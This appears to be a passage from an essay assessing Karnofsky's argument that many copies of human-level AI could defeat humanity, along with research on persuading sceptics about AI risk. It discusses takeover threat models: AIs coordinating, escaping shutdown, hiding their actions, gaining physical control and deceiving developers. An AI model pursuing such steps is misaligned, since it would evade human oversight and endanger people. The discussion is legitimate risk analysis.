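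### Defeat without extinction

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the think tank RAND, led a 2025 study called *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. He explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team, like Karnofsky, set aside whether AI would try. They asked only whether it could succeed in killing everyone. The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this by examining nuclear war, disease and climate change.

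They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads. They considered an engineered pandemic a plausible extinction threat, but a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and some communities would isolate themselves. Ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everyone, but deliberately releasing much stronger greenhouse gases could. Vermeer thought extinction would be immensely hard to bring about, but not impossible. An AI would have to adopt extinction as its goal, gain control of the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep itself running without humans.

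RAND's study tests a much more demanding outcome than Karnofsky's "defeat", which includes enslaving or containing people. It deliberately excludes global catastrophe and the collapse of society. Of the study's four requirements, Karnofsky treats the AI's goal as a separate question, and AIs that kept some people alive to work for them might not need to be able to survive without humans. They would still need physical control, human help and secrecy, and premise 4 has to show that they could get them. RAND's findings therefore identify the hardest practical steps in the numbers argument but don't refute it.

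In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, criticised the study, arguing that conquerors seldom kill everyone. It cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, then surrendered, so the group says the attackers had to kill only about 0.01 per cent of the population. The principle is sound, but the figure is misleading because a German army had already invaded the Netherlands and could occupy it. AIs that could threaten a city would still need a way to govern the people who surrendered.

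AIs that killed everyone would have to maintain their own hardware and power supply. One commenter on Karnofsky's post suggested that they could run on existing chips and salvaged parts for decades before they had to manufacture new ones. Another replied that even this would take many thousands of robots with human-like bodies, and guessed that a million would probably be enough. If the AIs kept people alive to do the maintenance instead, they would need fewer robots for it, but they would have to stop billions of people from sabotaging the work.

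## Whether the argument persuades sceptics

Karnofsky wrote for people who have trouble taking AI takeover seriously, but most of the recorded reactions come from people who already followed the debate. Their comments show which parts of the argument readers struggled with, but are poor evidence of how many sceptics changed their minds.

### What readers made of it

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has recorded the Cold Takes post for its students, and the readings for the AI Safety Fundamentals course on governance also include work by Karnofsky. Teachers evidently find the post useful, but people who sign up for such a course have already decided that the subject deserves their time. BlueDot's link to the original text opens at the section on superintelligence, just below the paragraph in which Karnofsky asks readers to assume that AIs are hostile, so a student who starts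 there could easily miss the assumption.

In the LessWrong discussion of the Cold Takes post, the reader who made the comparison with slave revolts guessed that Karnofsky had designed the post for people who don't expect AI to surpass humans. This reader didn't find it "particularly persuasive", but added that its persuasiveness was an empirical question. The reader who checked the number of copies against language models was suspicious of the number at first, but largely came to accept it. That is the clearest case of the post changing someone's mind, and it concerns only the second premise.

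One sceptic to whom the post was recommended called it "more of the same nonsense" and complained that clever people overrate intelligence and forget about brute force. This is an odd objection, because Karnofsky's argument is about AIs outnumbering people. But he summarises the superpowers Bostrom attributes to a superintelligence before setting them aside, so a reader who expects an argument about superintelligence may think he is making one.

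A more sympathetic reader, writing on the EA Forum, accepted the logic but still resisted it. He was grateful to Karnofsky for making the case to a sceptical audience, but noticed that other parts of him were frightened or had serious objections. He was tempted to tell his "stupid reptile brain" to shut up, but found that this didn't help. One of his objections was that Karnofsky had assumed, without saying so, something like a central planner that could keep an accurate picture of the world and direct the whole population of AIs. He wanted to know which abilities that would take, and what warning signs people would see as AIs acquired them. His discomfort was more than squeamishness, because it led him to the argument's least supported premise.

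*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* was meant to become a story, as the AI researcher Richard Ngo had suggested, but its author struggled to write it that way without first working out the argument for himself.

### From "could" to "should worry"

Karnofsky argues that people should worry about misaligned AI as soon as they accept that AI could defeat them. In the Cold Takes post, he says that anyone about to build such a system should consider whether it would be dangerous by asking "Why wouldn't it be?" instead of why it would be.

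One critic objected that Karnofsky had explained how AIs that were already malicious could win, but had sidestepped the question sceptics ask, which is why an AI indifferent to people would decide to kill them all. Karnofsky answered this kind of objection in the comments, saying that he was taking things "one step at a time" and would cover motives in later posts. Other writers have also treated motive separately. *But why would the AI kill us?*, for example, is a post devoted to the critic's question.

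The reply is a fair defence of the claim that AI could win. It doesn't support the claim that people should already be worried, because the danger also depends on how likely AIs are to try. Someone who thinks the chance of an attempt is one in a billion has little reason to care whether it would succeed.

Everyone under forty could probably defeat everyone over forty if they all coordinated. Hardly anyone worries about this, because people have thousands of years of experience of how the young treat their parents. Power and coordination are therefore not enough to shift the burden of proof to sceptics. The burden shifts because AI would be unfamiliar as well as powerful. People have no comparable record of how human-level AIs behave once they could win, and developers train them by methods that may produce goals nobody chose. These are good reasons to demand evidence of safety before building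 such systems. But a sceptic can try to supply that evidence, for instance by pointing out that companies select AIs for being useful and discard those that misbehave, and the two sides are then arguing about AIs' motives after all.

Karnofsky also started with capability because he expected to be "miscommunicating in pretty much any conversation about AI" with anyone who didn't believe that AI could defeat humanity. This order suits sceptics who think software on a server can't hurt anybody, since discussing its goals with them is pointless until that doubt is settled. Sceptics who doubt that AI would have a motive will still disagree after reading the post.

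Both doubts turn up in *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), a study of how guests on the Lex Fridman podcast argued about AI. The researchers used language models to break the guests' remarks into premises and conclusions. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the resulting arguments and had no reservations about 196. The researchers then compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones and found 7,526 contradictory pairs. Of the underlying disagreements, 40 per cent were about cause and effect, 26 per cent were about forecasts, and only 11 per cent were about values.

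Ten of the optimistic guests argued that there was no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Six of the optimists' arguments relied on the idea that AI lacks the drives that would lead it to do harm, because people design it and it doesn't evolve. Karnofsky's argument avoids the first objection, at least with guests who accept human-level AI, but he leaves the second for later. His post also offers little to answer Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, who expects personal AI assistants to block other AIs' attempts to persuade people, as a spam filter blocks junk mail. LeCun can accept that there will be hundreds of millions of AIs and still disagree with Karnofsky, because he expects many of them to protect people.

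Koçak and colleagues studied statements by podcast guests, who are better informed than most sceptics. What the guests said may also differ from what would change their minds. Still, the pattern suggests that an argument about capability can settle only part of the dispute.

### Whether the premises are conservative

Karnofsky replaces the assumption of superintelligence with mass copying and coordination among AIs. Whether he assumes less overall depends on how likely the sceptic finds these compared with superintelligence.

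A more plausible first premise needn't lead to a more plausible conclusion. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of human-level AI this century at 50 per cent and the chance of superintelligence at 10 per cent (these figures, and those that follow, are invented). If AI reaches human level, she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it will be copied in large numbers, a 20 per cent chance that the copies will then coordinate against people, a 50 per cent chance that they will escape shutdown, and a 50 per cent chance that they will go on to win. That makes the overall chance of takeover 2 per cent. A superintelligence might be a single system, with no need to coordinate. If she thinks it has a 20 per cent chance of being hostile and would certainly win if it were, the overall chance is also 2 per cent.

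The argument rests on modest assumptions about each AI's ability, but rather bold ones about their number and how well they would work together. It is still useful because it gives people who doubt superintelligence a separate reason for concern. Anyone who takes both routes to AI takeover seriously should be more worried than if there were only one.

The two routes may also be stages of a single route. Several readers on LessWrong objected that AIs wouldn't stay at human level for long, since nothing about that level would stop them improving. Karnofsky can accept this, because a large population of AI researchers is an obvious way to get to superintelligence. His human-level ceiling therefore works best as an assumption for the sake of argument. A sceptic who takes it as a forecast may feel misled when the conversation returns to much smarter machines.

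### The danger of convincing people of half the case

In a 2023 essay about spreading messages on AI, Karnofsky described how persuasion could backfire. Suppose someone tries to convince a friend that AI could be extremely powerful and that building it carelessly could be disastrous. The first point is easier to understand, so the friend accepts only that one and rushes to make sure that the right people build powerful AI first. Karnofsky said he had seen something like this happen in several significant cases, which he didn't feel free to describe. He worried most about national security officials, whom he considered too inclined to think that if AI is dangerous, their own country must build it first.

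His 2022 post runs some of this risk, because its most memorable claim is that a single developer might command a workforce of hundreds of millions. A defence minister could read that as a reason to hurry. Karnofsky still listed the post among his recommended pieces. He reasoned that warning of a conflict between AI and all humans is different from saying "AI is powerful", because an AI that turns on everyone also turns on whoever built it. That distinction helps only if the reader believes the AI might turn. A minister who remembers the numbers but regards the hostility as a thought experiment is in the same position as the friend.

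Karnofsky's remedy was to help people understand how and why an AI could come to have dangerous goals and deceive its developers, because otherwise the worry might sound like "lazy anthropomorphism". He asked communicators to aim for listeners who could hold their own in a detailed discussion, rather than ones who simply agree that "AI safety is important". By that standard, the 2022 post is incomplete without its sequel on motives, and a teacher or campaigner who uses it alone is doing what Karnofsky later warned against.

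### Other ways to make the case

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the charity Karnofsky criticised in 2012 under its earlier name, still argues from superintelligence. In *The Problem*, an introduction published in 2025, its researchers predict "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. According to a summary of the piece, they hold that nobody can predict in detail what a superintelligence would do, but that most of the goals it might have would be very bad for people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the case at greater length that year in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

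MIRI's readers therefore get an answer to the question Karnofsky postpones, but they have to accept the premise he avoids, and many don't. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI accused Yudkowsky of overstating what intelligence alone can do, citing his 2008 claim that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. *Some thoughts on messaging around alignment with respect to advanced AI systems* regards misaligned AI as an existential threat, yet even it calls some arguments for a rapid takeover by superintelligence "magical" and doesn't blame sceptics for doubting them. These are individual opinions, but they fit Karnofsky's impression that the idea of superintelligence puts people off.

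Unlike Karnofsky, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, keeps superintelligence but plays down the rogue machine, because many people find it implausible and wrongly conclude that there is no existential risk. He argues that the main danger is the power that superintelligence would give to whoever uses it, and the ease with which people could then make dangerous technologies. His version therefore avoids an objection that Karnofsky's still faces from sceptics who doubt that machines would turn against their makers.

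Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds a view closer to Karnofsky's, but their agreement isn't independent support, because Karnofsky works for him and is his brother-in-law. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". As in Karnofsky's calculation, the developer runs copies of the model on the computers that trained it, in this case millions of copies. Each copy thinks 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, so 3 million of the fastest would do as much thinking as Karnofsky's 300 million. But Amodei's AIs are each "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" in most fields, so he gives up Karnofsky's modest premise about ability. His image is easy to grasp, though, because people already know that a country can be powerful even if no citizen is.

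The two men also differ in tone. Amodei blames a backlash against AI safety partly on advocates whose language sounded like religion or science fiction, and he asks people to discuss the risks soberly and factually and to admit uncertainty. Karnofsky compares misaligned AI to the *Terminator* films, "minus the time travel and the part where humans win". The joke may relax readers who already find the subject absurd, or it may confirm their view.

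### A human-level ceiling as AI improves

AI has improved faster than many people expected when Karnofsky wrote. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, point out that by 2025 AI systems were good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, over a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted in 2021. It is now harder to treat human experts' ability as a natural limit.

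In 2022, Karnofsky's human-level ceiling let people who doubted that machines would ever outdo experts follow the argument anyway. Some of those people will have since changed their minds, and they can go straight to Amodei's version. Others may now find the ceiling suspicious because it seems to ignore the news. But Karnofsky's definition covers a system that can do everything a remote worker can, and mathematical proof is only one kind of work. An AI can surpass everyone at mathematics and still be worse than a competent person at running a secret operation.

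The human-level ceiling is still useful when addressing people who doubt that intelligence brings power. They can point out that AI has become very good at mathematics and the world is still under human control. An argument based on the number of AIs might persuade them where one based on greater intelligence wouldn't, because everyone agrees that large organised groups can be powerful. Someone presenting the argument today could say that even if AI never becomes better than the best people at strategy, hacking or persuasion, there could be enough of it to be dangerous. This assumption is weaker than "AI will never be smarter than a human", and progress in mathematics doesn't contradict it.

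### What experiments have found

No published experiment appears to have tested Karnofsky's post or the numbers argument on sceptics. The closest evidence concerns other arguments for AI risk, and it is mixed.

For *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, Gates and Burns (2022) had about 28 machine-learning researchers rate eight introductory readings for how much they liked them, agreed with them and learned from them. Three posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt received the highest ratings. Ajeya Cotra's explanation of why alignment could be hard, a guest post on Karnofsky's blog, came second to last, and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on power-seeking AI came last. The researchers complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and asked for empirical evidence.

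Karnofsky's post has a thought experiment about another planet and a calculation based on a speculative forecast, so these researchers might well have disliked it too. But the ratings don't measure persuasion. One commenter noted that the least popular readings were the most direct about existential risk, and a gentle reading can be popular because it makes weaker claims. Participants also rated a talk by Gates near the top, possibly out of politeness.

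The public seems to respond weakly to existential risk in any form. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk performed worst in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, find it hard to relate to unprecedented dangers, and underestimate exponential growth. The last would be a particular problem for Karnofsky, who asks readers to imagine a population of AIs that pays for its own expansion. However, the researchers wanted to know what would move people to act rather than what they believe, and they cite polls in which about 60 per cent of people already say they are concerned about losing control of AI.

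Karnofsky's own priorities are almost the reverse. He wrote in 2022 that if unemployment or misinformation were the biggest dangers from AI, he would probably still be working on global poverty. He can't make his case by switching to the popular messages, because someone can worry about jobs without accepting anything about takeover. But it may be possible to connect the popular concerns to his. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, reports that one sequence of messages appealed to men and women on both sides of American politics. It began with present harms such as job losses, moved on to the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophes. The findings come from focus groups, which can suggest an approach but can't measure its effect.

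Arguments from superintelligence can shift some audiences' views. Kestin and Soares surveyed people at a Harvard event where Soares presented the case from his book and answered objections. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

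This counts against the idea that superintelligence always puts newcomers off. But the newcomers weren't sceptics. They arrived with estimates much like everyone else's, and they had all chosen to attend a talk on a book with an alarming title. Kestin and Soares also had no comparison group that heard a different argument, and one of them was the speaker.

Researchers who have compared arguments for AI risk directly have struggled to identify the most persuasive one. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) tested several essays on roughly 2,600 of the blog's readers and found little evidence that any was more persuasive than the others. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports four polls of Americans, repeated because the first results were confusing. A commenter on that post noticed that adding counterarguments had reversed the effect.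 Karnofsky mentions several objections to his argument, and if the commenter is right, that may matter more than which argument he chose.

To test the argument directly, researchers could give randomly chosen sceptics either the superintelligence argument or the numbers argument, at the same length. They would then ask separately how likely AIs would be to win a conflict with humanity and how likely they would be to start one. If the numbers argument raised only the estimate of AIs winning, it would have achieved what Karnofsky wanted from his first post, but the readers might be no more worried than before.
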